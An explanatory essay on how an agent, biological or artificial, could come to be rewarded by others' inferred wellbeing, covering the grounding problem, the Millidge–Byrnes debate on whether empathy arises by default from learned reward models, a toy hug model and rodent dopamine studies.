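# How an agent can be rewarded by the wellbeing of others that it can only infer

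## The problem of rewarding what cannot be sensed

People commonly feel bad when someone they care about is suffering, even if they only hear about it by telephone. Suppose a friend rings in tears to say that her father has died. Within seconds the listener feels miserable and starts thinking about how to help. Yet nothing has physically hurt the listener, who is sitting comfortably in a warm room, listening to a call no louder than any other. Only the listener's beliefs about the friend have changed.

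No sense organ detects what another individual feels. The brain has to guess, and then something has to make that guess affect the person as a burn or a missed meal does. Neuroscientists and psychologists have long studied how this happens. More recently, some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the question because they want to build systems that care how people are faring. Much of the vocabulary for describing how the guess comes to matter is from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent learns from reward.

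### Reward and the models that predict it

Reward here means a signal inside the learner that makes it more or less likely to repeat whatever led to the signal. Punishment is negative reward. Eating cheese triggers reward signals in a mouse's brain if the mouse is hungry, but the cheese itself is not a reward, as Steven Byrnes (2025) points out in *Social drives 1*.

Some reward is innate, produced by circuits that the genome specifies. These circuits lie mostly in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, two old structures deep in the brain. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a small population of hypothalamic neurons that respond to undernourishment by making the animal hungry, rewarding it for getting food, and turning down fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

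An animal has to learn most other things. Its world model is the learned internal representation it uses to predict its surroundings. Byrnes favours an account in which the cortex starts out close to blank and builds this model by finding patterns in sensory input, and then patterns among those patterns. Other individuals are part of the surroundings, and a model that tracks their moods will predict their behaviour far better than one that treats them as inanimate objects. For that reason, Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, expects the ability to infer others' mental states to emerge in any sufficiently capable world model, though having this ability does not imply caring about others.

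The last piece is the learned reward model, a function that takes a state of the world model and predicts the reward that goes with it. An agent needs one because it cannot experience every situation, and because planning requires judging situations that have not happened yet. Millidge treats this as ordinary supervised learning. The agent collects pairs of a world-model state *s* and the reward *r* that came with it, adjusts a function *f* until *f*(*s*) is close to *r*, and then applies *f* to new states. For example, a child who has burned a hand on one stove will keep away from a different stove.

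### The grounding problem

The pain of a burn fits this picture easily. Nerve endings in the skin respond to damage, and their fibres run to much the same places in everyone, so the genome can specify a circuit there that produces a punishment signal. Turner (2022) makes the same point about vision in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. The retina's output cells are in predictable locations, so the genome could specify a crude detector for cute faces and connect it to reward.

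A circuit that took shape before birth cannot identify the pattern of neural activity that stands for "my friend is unhappy", because that pattern depends on which friends a person has, what language they speak and what else they have learned. Byrnes, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), describes the world model as a vast number of unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". One such pattern is active when a person thinks of a friend's grief, but a different one would be active in someone else's brain.

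To learn how what it senses relates to a friend's unhappiness, the brain needs a teaching signal that is on when the friend is unhappy and off when she is not, so that it can correct its guesses. The obvious candidate is the unhappiness itself, but no sense organ detects that. Learning therefore doesn't solve the problem unless someone can explain where the teaching signal comes from.

The grounding problem is the question of how fixed, innate circuits can respond to the right contents of a world model when those contents carry no labels. The name comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how the symbols in a thinking system connect to things in the world. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, writing in the magazine Asterisk, gives the example of the shame a person feels after blundering in front of an important scientist, even though the hypothalamus contains no representation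 of "important scientist".

Turner considers and rejects the idea that the genome could specify a circuit that checks a particular place in the brain for the concept of a person. If every brain learns edges first, then shapes, then people, the concept might settle in roughly the same place each time. But the brains of people born blind develop a very different layout, so the circuit would check the wrong place, and these people would lose whatever concern for others depended on it. Turner ended up giving about a 3% chance that the genome has direct access to several mental events of this kind, down from 8%.

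One reader of Turner's essay objected that evolution must have solved the problem many times. The reader suggested that an innate circuit need only match its target roughly, at one early stage, after which the learned concept can take over. Goslings do something similar. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, they fix on a conspicuous object, nearly always their mother but occasionally something else, such as a boot, and follow it from then on. Another reader pointed out that animals had elaborate control systems for hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex, and that evolution could have tied the newer learning machinery to those. Turner accepted much of this but did not see how it made love of one's family any easier to specify. Both replies seem reasonable, but they are still proposals for solving the grounding problem, since each relies on a signal with a fixed location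 to stand in for the concept.

Fear of spiders shows how a stand-in of that sort might work. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem that operates independently of the cortex, can apparently pick out simple patterns of shape and motion, such as something small and dark that skitters. A spider in plain view can therefore trigger an innate reaction. Most people will also flinch if someone tells them there is a spider behind them, even though they see nothing skittering and no sequence of speech sounds is innately a warning about spiders.

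Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that this reaction could not last if punishment came only from the visual detector. At first the learned reward model would give the thought of an unseen spider a bad score, because the thought resembles the sight of one. But no punishment would follow the thought, so the model would soon learn to distinguish the two. A person who saw a spider could then feel better just by shutting their eyes. The fear can persist only if the thought itself triggers real punishment.

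Byrnes suggests that the brain also learns to predict its own innate reactions, an idea Marblestone explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025). Some neurons in the amygdala, for instance, might predict whether a flinch is coming. Their input includes the concept of a spider, and even the word, and their output can itself trigger the flinch.

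The arrangement works for spiders because a spider is sometimes in view, and the innate detector then gives the predictor a correct answer to learn from. The friend on the telephone is a harder case because the listener never senses her grief directly, so a predictor of it gets no such answers.

### Four reactions that people call empathy

People would ordinarily say that the listener feels empathy. Researchers use the word loosely too. *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale* (2025) describes a "glaring variety" of definitions and measures. At least four things need separate names, because evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

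Emotional contagion means coming to share another's emotional state when perceiving it, with or without understanding whose it is. *The emergence of human prosociality* (2014) reports that newborns cry when they hear another baby cry, but not when they hear an equally loud sound of another kind or a recording of themselves. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* reviews the finding that infants can tell their own cries from another infant's, which is hard to reconcile with psychoanalysts' earlier explanation that such crying comes from a blurred boundary between self and other. Still, newborns' crying gives no sign that they infer the other baby's feelings or try to help.

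Cognitive empathy is estimating what another feels, without necessarily caring. *Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) gives the example of someone who is very good at imagining other people's perspectives and uses this skill to capture and torture them. Such a torturer needs to estimate the victim's pain accurately but is not distressed by it.

Sympathy means finding another's good state rewarding and their bad state unpleasant, so that one is moved to help. A child who worries about a teddy bear left out in the rain and runs to fetch it has sympathy in this sense. The bear has no feelings, so the child can't be catching its emotion or estimating it correctly. Sympathy always depends on a guess about how the other is doing, but that guess can be entirely wrong.

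Harm aversion is giving up some benefit to avoid harming another. The definition concerns only behaviour. A pharmacist shows harm aversion by turning down a lucrative sale because the rules forbid selling a drug that would injure the buyer, even if the pharmacist feels nothing and pictures nobody's suffering. An animal that forgoes food to spare its neighbour a shock also shows harm aversion, but the experimenter still has to find out whether sympathy, contagion or something else caused it.

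### Why selection would favour a link

Natural selection can favour animals that are rewarded by another's welfare. Young mammals die unless they are fed and kept warm, and a mother who finds her pups' distress unpleasant will act to relieve it. *Empathy as a driver of prosocial behaviour* (Decety, Bartal and colleagues, 2016) traces empathy to parental care and the bonds between kin. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when relatedness times the recipient's gain in reproductive success exceeds the helper's loss. It can also favour helping non-relatives if they return the help. Norway rats live in colonies that sometimes exceed 150 animals, and *The social life of Norway rats* (Schweinfurth, 2020) describes them grooming one another, sharing food and exchanging favours. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* (Keysers and Gazzola, 2023) notes that catching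 a neighbour's fear is useful whoever the neighbour is, because the same danger may be approaching the observer. Animals even react to the alarm calls of other species. Help that requires a sacrifice, however, is worthwhile only towards kin or likely reciprocators. We would therefore expect fear contagion to be fairly indiscriminate and sympathy to be more selective, so explaining why animals catch fear does not yet explain why they help.

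### A formula and three questions

A small piece of bookkeeping keeps the different theories comparable:

**total reward = own reward + *w* × welfare estimate**

Own reward is what the agent gets from its own body and circumstances. The welfare estimate is its guess, from a learned model, at how well another individual is faring. The coupling weight *w* sets how much the estimate counts in the agent's reward, and with which sign. Brains are surely messier than this, and an agent that cares about several individuals would need a term for each.

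The listener could drive to the friend's house, which would lower the listener's own reward by 1 unit but, the listener expects, raise the friend's welfare from −6 to −2. If *w* is 0.5, that improvement is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 units to the listener, who goes. If *w* is 0.1, it is worth only 0.4 and the listener stays at home. A torturer who reads a victim perfectly and feels nothing has a *w* of zero. When *w* is negative, another's misery is pleasant, which is schadenfreude, and another's happiness is unpleasant, which is one form of envy. Because the formula uses estimated rather than actual welfare, a listener who wrongly decides that the friend is coping well gets the same relief as one who has helped.

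The formula leaves open where the estimate comes from, what sets the size and sign of *w*, and why learning does not erase the link.

An estimate of another's wellbeing might come from innate responses to cues. A cry is a sound, so the genome can specify a detector for it, much as it can for skittering shapes. Byrnes allows in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that something this simple could explain why rats help each other, if a rat squeaks in a certain way when happy and other rats find the squeak rewarding to hear. Such cues would explain a listener's reaction to the first few seconds of a tearful telephone call, but not to a friend who gives the same news in a level voice or in a letter.

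A self-trained predictor learns to predict feelings from the agent's own states, and the agent then applies it to someone else. The agent can't sense the other's feelings to train the predictor, but its own body provides a training signal whenever it is hurt. In Byrnes's example of a punch in the stomach, the brain learns which states of its world model go with cringing, and "his stomach is getting punched" overlaps enough with "my stomach is getting punched" to produce a weaker version of the same signal. The drawback is that the predictor estimates what the agent would feel in the other's place, so someone who hates parties may pity a friend who is enjoying one.

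Labels can also come from outside the agent. A parent tells a child "that hurt her feelings", and an engineer can train an AI system on people's ratings of their own wellbeing. The learner then does not have to assume that others are like it. But it depends on the honesty and insight of whoever supplies the labels, and it will learn to predict what people report, which may differ from how they are doing.

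The coupling weight *w* needs its own explanation, because an agent can estimate another's wellbeing accurately whatever the value of *w*. A person's *w* is high for their child, low for most strangers and sometimes negative for a rival. Byrnes has proposed an innate circuit in which a friend-or-enemy signal sets the sign of *w* and momentary arousal sets its size. That would explain why a boss's displeasure can affect someone more than a neighbour's, even if the person likes both.

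The most puzzling of the three questions is perhaps why the link lasts. The learned reward model keeps adjusting towards the reward that actually arrives. Suppose it begins by scoring "my friend is in pain" at −5, because that state resembles "I am in pain". The friend's pain does nothing to the listener's own skin, so the innate reward is 0. If each episode removes a fifth of the error, ten episodes bring the score to about −0.5, and *w* approaches zero. By this reasoning, adults should be indifferent to one another, but most are not. Millidge holds that concern for others arises by default from the way learned reward models generalise, while Byrnes thinks that it would fade almost at once without a specific evolved mechanism to maintain it.

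## Does concern for others come free with a learned reward model?

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge argues that empathy was present by default, and that evolution then expanded it in some directions and often had to weaken it in others, such as towards rivals. Evolutionary explanations usually treat empathy as a special ability that natural selection built for its benefits.

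### How one's own experience might spill over

Millidge's argument starts from the premise that reward is low-dimensional, perhaps a single number at any moment, while the state of the world model is high-dimensional because it depends on the activity of an enormous number of neurons. The reward model therefore has to generalise from the few states an animal has experienced to all the others.

The next premise is that a good world model compresses what it learns. One concept of pain that can be combined with whoever is in pain takes less storage and data than one concept for oneself and an unrelated one for everybody else. Millidge estimates that a completely self-centred world model would need at least twice as much of both. "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" should therefore produce similar patterns of activity, and some neurons (so-called mirror neurons) should respond to both.

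The last premise is that the reward model generalises smoothly, giving similar values to similar states. It has learned from the agent's own injuries that pain is bad, so it rates her pain as somewhat bad too. In the earlier formula, *w* is then above zero, although nothing in the agent's innate reward refers to anyone else. Millidge calls this a misgeneralisation because the model is wrongly predicting the agent's own reward.

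Millidge thinks the same mistake happens in two places. In the reward model, it produces the wish to help, and in a separate predictor of bodily reactions, mainly in the amygdala, it produces the wince on seeing someone else hurt. An idealised planner that could look up the exact value of any imagined state would not need a learned reward model, so it could understand other minds very well without caring about any of them.

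### More concern for more similar beings

If concern comes from overlap, more overlap should produce more concern. Suppose that ten features of the world model are active whenever the agent is in pain, and that the pain has a reward of −1. A linear reward model whose weights start at zero will learn a weight of −0.1 for each feature. It will then assign −0.8 to another person's pain if that pain activates eight of those features, −0.5 to a dog's if it activates five, and −0.2 to a fish's if it activates two. Millidge predicts that empathy increases continuously with similarity to the agent. Millidge also expects some empathy in essentially all mammals, and in birds, because they too combine a learned world model with older circuits that dispense reward.

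People's feelings about other species do follow such a gradient. In *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) had 3,500 raters make choices about photographs of a wide range of organisms. Empathy fell steeply with the time since a species' ancestors split from ours, then levelled off at a minimum.

Millidge would expect this gradient, but other explanations also predict it. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, attributes it largely to faces, eyes, voices and movements that resemble our own, with pets and children's stories also contributing. An innate detector for faces or cries would respond more to a dog than to a fish even if the observer's reward model did not generalize from its own experience to other animals. The gradient is therefore weak evidence for Millidge's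 mechanism in particular.

The prediction about mammals is also hard to test by looking for empathy. One reader of Byrnes's reply to Millidge objected that some mammals, especially territorial ones, show no general empathy. But Millidge allows that evolution can suppress the default empathy, so a species without general empathy would refute the theory only if one could show that nothing was suppressing that empathy.

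Millidge acknowledges that the same reasoning gives grounds both for and against expecting AI to be concerned for humans. A system that has learned from human text may represent human experiences in great detail, but it has no human body, and its states may have little in common with ours. Larger models might generalise more widely, or they might draw finer distinctions between themselves and us.

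### Tofu and feta

Byrnes replied in October 2024 with *Against empathy-by-default*, which argues against spillover with an example of two foods. Tofu and feta look alike, and people can pick up either with a fork. But liking tofu doesn't make an adult like feta; people try both and form separate opinions.

Byrnes then compares "me eating tofu" with "my friend Ahmed eating tofu". Someone eats tofu in both cases, but I taste it, chew it and get full only in the first. Adults don't confuse the two, which raises the question of why feelings about one should affect feelings about the other.

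To predict events well, the world model has to distinguish my eating from Ahmed's, since they have different consequences. The reward model can use that distinction, and since only my eating brings innate reward, it will learn to assign value to my eating and not to Ahmed's. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to my comfort and Ahmed's.

Byrnes accepts that there is some spillover at first. A child who loves tofu may feel well disposed towards feta on first seeing it, but only until the first bite, or until someone explains that it is a different food. A baby who likes hugs may enjoy seeing someone else get one, but Byrnes doubts that the feeling would last five minutes. The overlap in meaning does last, since thinking about anyone eating tofu activates neurons that represent tofu, and Byrnes thinks evolved circuits may use that overlap.

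### The two-feature hug example

A very small reward model can show both Millidge's spillover and Byrnes's unlearning:

**predicted reward = *a* × (a hug is happening) + *b* × (it is happening to me)**

Each feature is 1 when true and 0 when false. A hug for the agent brings a reward of 1, and a hug for someone else brings 0. After each event, the learner subtracts its prediction from the reward and adds 0.2 times the difference to the weight of every feature that was 1.

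At first the agent experiences only its own hugs. Both features are active every time, so *a* and *b* rise together from zero until each reaches 0.5. The model now perfectly predicts the reward from the agent's own hugs, and it assigns a value of 0.5 to another's hug, although the agent has never seen one. Weights of 0 and 1 would have fitted the same experience equally well, so the agent can't yet tell which weights are right.

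Then the agent sees someone else get a hug. It predicts a reward of 0.5 and receives none, an error of −0.5, so *a* drops to 0.4. The weight *b* doesn't change because its feature was inactive. The next time the agent itself is hugged, it predicts 0.9 and receives 1, so both weights rise by 0.02. If the two kinds of hug keep alternating, the weights change as follows.

| Pairs of hugs (one seen, one received) | *a*, the value of another's hug | *b*, the extra value of its being mine |
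|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

The spillover fades more slowly than it would if the agent only watched, because the agent's own hugs keep pushing *a* back up. But the values still end up at *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, because only those predict both kinds of event correctly.

The example also shows a gap in the argument from efficiency. The agent uses a single concept of a hug for both itself and others, and one additional feature is enough to remove its concern for them. Byrnes's argument therefore doesn't require a world model that doubles every concept, which would be wasteful.

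### What could stop the unlearning

Hiding the second feature from the reward model could preserve the agent's concern for others. With equal numbers of own and others' hugs, the best single weight would then be 0.5 and would stay there, but the agent would value its own hugs at half their worth. Byrnes raised this option in a comment on Millidge's post and thought it would be difficult to implement.

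Byrnes also mentioned regularisation, a family of methods that keep a learner from fitting its data too closely, but didn't see how it would help. It helps a little in the hug example. If we add a penalty of a tenth of the sum of the squared weights to the squared errors on one hug of each kind, *a* settles at about 0.08. That might explain a slight concern for others, but people sometimes completely change their lives for someone else.

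A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that an agent's environment might produce concern for others. Young social animals depend on others, so another's good fortune often does predict their own. If others' hugs led to a reward of 1 for the agent three times in ten, *a* would settle around 0.3. Byrnes answered that people readily drop what they learned in childhood once circumstances change. Someone who was forbidden to drive as a child starts driving without hesitation on reaching the legal age. Concern based on personal advantage should likewise disappear when the advantage does, and we don't think someone who is kind only when it benefits them cares about anyone else.

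Cringing is perhaps the most awkward case for Byrnes, because adults still tense up when they see someone punched in the stomach. Byrnes argues that a needless cringe does almost no harm. If a flicker at the edge of vision has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, it is worth tensing about fifty times to be ready once, so the brain should learn only slowly from false alarms. Byrnes also guesses that the brain devotes something like 10,000 times as many neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad as to deciding whether to cringe. Whatever the true figure, the distinction between these two processes seems sound. People could keep wincing at others' pain after losing the wish to help, so an experiment that measures winces may provide little evidence about helping.

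Millidge conceded part of Byrnes's objection in the comments on *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, agreeing that people lose a lot of empathy with age and experience and become desensitised to things they see often. To explain the cases where empathy persists, Millidge mainly suggested that the brain uses the signal before learning removes it. The brain could pass the prediction error to another region, which would work out whether the other individual is a friend or an enemy and then deliver real reward or punishment. If that region delivered a reward of 0.5 whenever a friend got a hug, *a* would stay at 0.5 because there would be no error left to correct.

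This would explain why concern lasts, but it gives up much of the claim that concern comes by default with a learned reward model. Byrnes asked how the region would recognise a friend, which is the grounding problem again, and Millidge had no detailed answer. Byrnes's own proposal also relies on an evolved mechanism, an innate circuit that detects the brain's brief guesses about others' feelings and controls when learning happens. The two positions are therefore closer than their titles suggest, since both hold that the overlap in meaning arises by default but now need something else to explain how it produces lasting concern.

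Millidge also agreed with another reader that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect. For AI, Millidge offered the effect only as a starting point that designers could try to strengthen through training.

### Simulating someone without caring

The idea that people understand others by using their own machinery is much older than this exchange. Preston and de Waal (2002), in *Empathy*, set out the perception-action model, in which attending to another's state automatically activates the observer's own representations of that state, and these set off bodily responses. Preston and de Waal used the model to explain why empathy increases with similarity, familiarity, past experience, teaching and the salience of the other's distress.

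Millidge credits this model in a footnote and presents the new contribution as showing that the ability did not have to evolve specially. That idea is also partly older, since *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* describes the shared representations in perception-action models as a by-product of the nervous system's efficient use of what it already had. The learned reward model is more distinctive to Millidge's account, and it is what Byrnes attacks. Accepting that seeing pain activates one's own representation of pain would still leave open why the response persists when no injury follows.

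*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (Sotala, 2023) emphasizes what the other person wants. Sotala doesn't care about ball-jointed dolls, but has a friend who collects them and is happy imagining how much the friend will enjoy a new one. The hypothesis is that people constantly simulate one another to get along, and that caring adds "a bit of an extra component" that makes it rewarding when the simulated person gets what they want. This avoids a weakness of simple spillover, which would project the observer's own taste in dolls onto the friend.

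Sotala's other examples show how much people can simulate each other without that component. Two people carrying a table usually know without speaking who should take which end. If one is a despot and the other a servant, the servant takes the longer way round. Each has to predict what the other wants, even if they hate each other. Similarly, a reader of Byrnes's essay who plays strategy games described vividly imagining the opponent's dismay, and chuckling, when turning a losing game around at the last minute.

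Sotala infers that an AI able to work out what people want would already have most of the machinery for caring about it. Byrnes replied in the comments that the same could be said of any concept. An advanced AI will also understand "not killing everyone" and could equally be said to need only a bit of an extra component to value that, but the hard part is how that component works. Sotala answered that simulating others' preferences probably has a simpler and more natural description than most concepts, but admitted not knowing what architecture and reward function would produce the motivation. Sotala has a good case that the welfare estimate takes little extra machinery, but a much weaker case that *w* does too.

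### Observations that would separate the views

The views differ most clearly over what happens when an animal repeatedly sees another do well and gains nothing itself. Kashtelyan and colleagues (2014) came close to testing this in *Observation of reward delivery to a conspecific modulates dopamine release*. They measured dopamine in the ventral striatum of rats. This chemical typically rises when an outcome is better than expected and falls when it is worse. The rats either received sucrose pellets, watched through a mesh as another rat received them, or watched pellets drop into an empty chamber, according to *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* (Vázquez, Schneider and Roesch, 2022).

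On the first trial, dopamine release was higher when another rat got the pellet than when the pellet landed in the empty chamber, but on later trials it was lower. The rats' calls changed in the same direction, from 50 kHz calls, which go with pleasant events, to 22 kHz calls, which go with unpleasant ones.

The quick disappearance of the first response supports Byrnes's view. Unlearning alone does not explain the reversal, because it should leave the watcher indifferent. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that the rat came to understand that it would not be getting the food. If so, it may at first have been anticipating a pellet of its own. One of Millidge's readers had similarly pointed out that spillover might teach "chocolate is good for me" rather than "it is good that Beren has chocolate", and so lead to competition.

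Rats can distinguish the two outcomes. In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, one cue signaled that food was coming, and a light then showed which side would get it. Dopamine rose after the first cue, when the rat still had an even chance of being fed, and fell back to its earlier level as soon as the light indicated the other side. The light corresponds to the second feature in the hug example.

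Some concern for others persists anyway. *Sharing Positive Affective States Amongst Rodents* reviews work in which mice preferred feeding another mouse to feeding none, even though neither option ever gave the chooser any food. Rodents' preference for feeding others as well as themselves disappears when the recipient is a toy. If the mice had enough experience to unlearn spillover, spillover alone can't easily explain their preference. But an innate liking for some signal from a well-fed mouse could explain it just as well as a circuit like the one Byrnes proposes, so the result doesn't establish what maintains the preference.

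A sharper test would be to disable a candidate circuit in an adult animal and then follow its choices over many encounters. If Byrnes is right and this is the relevant circuit, the animal should still recognise others' states but gradually stop acting for their benefit. Under Millidge's original argument, its concern should remain.

An artificial agent would be simpler to use, because it has no innate social circuit unless someone builds one. The agent would need long experience of its own rewards and of others', and helping must never benefit it. If it still gave up reward to help, Byrnes would be wrong about the default. If it helped early in training and then stopped, Millidge's mechanism would be real but too short-lived to explain why adults care about one another.

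## An innate circuit that could read guesses about others' feelings

Byrnes thinks the overlap in meaning between "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" remains after any spillover of reward has faded. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which Byrnes substantially revised in May 2026, proposes that evolution made use of that overlap. In this proposal, innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem sometimes treat the output of a predictor trained on one's own experience as information about someone else.

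### Noticing another person

The proposal starts with innate detectors for other members of the species, which respond to cues such as faces, voices, gait, touch and smell. Byrnes is confident that nearly all animals have them, because nearly all have innate social behaviors such as mating, fighting, huddling and feeding their young. The detectors are crude and can respond to the wrong things, just as a spider detector will also respond to a centipede. Byrnes suggests that each detector triggers the same fast, involuntary reaction, the "social attention reflex".

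This reflex also has to work when nobody else is in the room. As with the fear of an unseen spider, a short-term predictor can learn to trigger it, because friends are sometimes physically present and the predictor can then be trained on the correct answers. Thinking about a friend on the telephone can therefore set off the reflex. But the resulting signal to the hypothalamus indicates only that the listener has someone in mind, not that the friend is grieving.

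### A predictor that learns only from its own body

When someone looking at a swamp imagines Taylor Swift's new dress, some visual areas of the cortex stop following what the eyes see. If a spider then skitters past, the brainstem pulls attention back, and those areas have to match the input from the eyes again. An itchy bite gets our attention as reliably as a sudden noise, and Byrnes thinks the brainstem has similar control over attention to interoception, the sense of the body's own state, which here includes pain and warmth.

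Byrnes then adds a predictor that takes the world model's concepts of feelings as input and learns to predict the body's actual state, such as whether the person is physiologically aroused. It learns only while the person is paying attention to their own body. At those times the concept of stress is active when the person is stressed, so the predictor can learn which unlabelled pattern stands for stress. AI researchers similarly train linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to find where a neural network represents some property.

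The restriction on learning matters because people often think about feelings they don't have. Someone reading a novel may feel at most mildly annoyed while following a character who is in a rage. If the predictor kept learning at such times, it would gradually associate the concept of rage with a calm body. Byrnes therefore supposes that its learning rate drops to zero whenever attention leaves the body, though it continues to produce output.

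One of Byrnes's critics doubted that attention could control learning so precisely. If a person sees a spider land on an exercise bike in a dark basement, the critic argued, everything they have in mind at that moment should become frightening, including the bike. Byrnes mostly agreed. He thought the brain probably does learn that the bike, the basement and the lighting are each weak evidence of danger, but that the effect would be too small to notice unless the person repeatedly saw spiders on exercise bikes.

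### Reading the feelings of someone else

Now suppose Zoe walks in. The social attention reflex draws the observer's attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from the observer's own body. The observer is then thinking about Zoe, and the concepts of feelings that best fit those thoughts become active. If she looks tense, the concept of stress becomes active, and the predictor responds much as it would to the observer's own stress. A gate in the hypothalamus or brainstem opens only during the reflex, so a signal that gets through it must be about someone else.

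In a reply to a reader, Byrnes explained that people learn from their own experience that smiling goes with pleasure. When Zoe smiles, this weakly activates the observer's concept of pleasure, which in turn weakly activates the predictor. The observer learned the association by feeling pleasure and smiling, and now uses it in reverse.

The brain also has to keep Zoe's feelings separate from the observer's feelings about Zoe. In the 2024 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Zoe is a tyrannical boss. One predictor takes its input from vision and has learned to predict stress for the observer when she arrives. The predictor that takes its input from concepts of feelings responds to how Zoe seems to feel. If she arrives in a good mood, the hypothalamus can get a warning of stress from the first predictor and a signal of pleasure from the second.

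This requires only an association between Zoe and stress, so the observer doesn't have to deliberately imagine being Zoe. It also works only for feelings. The hypothalamus has innate circuits for arousal, body temperature and pain, but none for saxophones, so it can't respond directly to an observer's inference that Zoe is looking at one. Byrnes concludes that innate social reactions can respond directly to what someone seems to feel, but not to what they see or think.

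During the phone call, thinking of the friend sets off the reflex, her news activates the listener's concept of grief, and the predictor's response passes through the gate. If this is right, the brain doesn't need an innate detector for another person's grief, because the listener's own past grief provided the training signal.

### Why learning does not erase the link

Learning could destroy the observer's concern in two places, one of which is the predictor. Whenever a friend gets a hug, the observer's concept of pleasure is active even though nobody is hugging the observer. If this mismatch counted as a prediction error, the predictor's response to the friend's pleasure would fade. In Byrnes's proposal this doesn't happen, because the learning rate is zero at that moment.

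The other is the learned reward model, which in the two-feature hug example reduced *a*, the value of another's hug, almost to zero. If the circuit produces a welfare estimate of 1 when the friend gets a hug, and the coupling weight *w* is 0.5, the hypothalamus issues a real reward of 0.5. This keeps *a* at 0.5, as would the reward from the extra brain region that Millidge suggested. The weight *b* also stays at 0.5, because the agent's own hugs still bring a reward of 1.

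Even if *a* had already fallen to zero, it would climb back to 0.5, because the friend's hugs would bring more reward than the model predicted. If *w* were 0.1, *a* would settle at 0.1. So the early spillover that Millidge describes might give a baby's concern for others a head start, but it wouldn't affect how much concern the adult ends up with.

*Social drives 1* describes this as a difference between generalising downstream and upstream of the reward signal. Millidge's spillover happens downstream, in the reward model, where the actual reward can correct it. The predictor of feelings generalises upstream, in the machinery that issues the reward, so the reward model is correct to rate the thought of a friend's pain as bad. As an everyday example of pleasure that comes purely from thinking, Byrnes describes suddenly realising that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment.

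One reader wondered whether someone who saw no human faces for months would lose their concern for others as their concepts drifted away from what the predictor had learned. Byrnes didn't think the theory makes a firm prediction, because adults can still understand memories from decades earlier, so their concepts probably drift very slowly.

Another doubted that the thought "she's happy" has enough in common with feeling happy, and suggested that people instead have innate responses to facial cues. Byrnes answered that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That is a good reply about faces, but blind people can hear, so people could still have an innate response to tone of voice.

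The same reader asked why people don't simply convince themselves that everyone is happy and enjoy the reward. Byrnes replied that people can't choose their thoughts that freely, just as someone at a desk in Boston can't decide to believe that they are scuba-diving off Madagascar. The world model learns by predicting what will happen, so a belief doesn't survive in it just because it is pleasant. But Byrnes's account also requires that wishing Sally were happy affect the predictor differently from believing that she is. Byrnes declined to explain this difference in public because that would mean discussing details of brain algorithms, so others can't check that step.

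### Friends, enemies and high stakes

A signal that Zoe is suffering produces compassion and a desire to help her only if the friend-or-enemy signal is positive. If the friend-or-enemy signal is negative, the result is spite and schadenfreude or, at the extreme, a physical attack. Byrnes expects to find this friend-or-enemy signal in the hypothalamus, as two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, much like those for hunger and fullness.

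The size of the reaction depends on how much the observer's arousal jumps on noticing the person, which Byrnes takes as a measure of how much is at stake. The locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem, can raise and lower arousal within half a second. In the earlier formula, *w* would then be roughly the friend-or-enemy setting times arousal. With invented numbers, *w* might be 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for a close friend, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for a pleasant stranger across the street, and −0.8 × 0.9 = −0.72 for a dangerous rival. Multiplication is a simplification, since Byrnes thinks very high arousal can also be unpleasant in itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed.

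The theory explains much less about what makes someone a friend. Byrnes suggests that people gradually come to register as friends if they are associated with good things, such as bringing food when one is hungry, but admits in *Social drives 1* to being hazy on the details. This gap is serious because the theory relies on the friend-or-enemy signal to explain why people feel sympathy for some individuals and pleasure at the suffering of others.

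A reader of that essay offered some awkward cases, such as a soldier who feels real compassion for a wounded enemy, or people who sometimes envy a friend for winning an award. Byrnes replied that the setting can flip within a second or two, depending on which aspect of a person one pays attention to. Someone who calls Genghis Khan's killings catastrophic but adds that he was a talented leader may switch from seeing him as an enemy to seeing him as a friend mid-sentence. Byrnes regards envy as frustrated craving, which need not involve another person. A child who watches Sally drink juice is unhappy for the same reason as a child who finds the juice missing from their own lunch bag.

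The reader found these answers sensible but felt that Byrnes was adding parts to the model along the way. That complaint seems fair, because if the setting can change within two seconds and nobody can measure it, the theory is compatible with almost any reaction to another person.

### Why the same circuit would make people want to be liked

Byrnes claims that this circuit also produces the wish to be liked. The social attention reflex is especially strong when someone makes eye contact with the observer or comes up and says "hey", and at those moments that person is usually thinking about the observer. If Zoe looks pleased at such a moment, the observer is rewarded while thinking that Zoe is pleased with them. Over time, the observer comes to want Zoe to like them.

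*Social drives 1* sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds, by whether the other person is a friend and whom they are thinking about.

| | The other person is not thinking about the observer | The other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: wanting them to be happy | Approval reward: wanting them to think well of the observer |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation reward: wanting to pick a fight with them |

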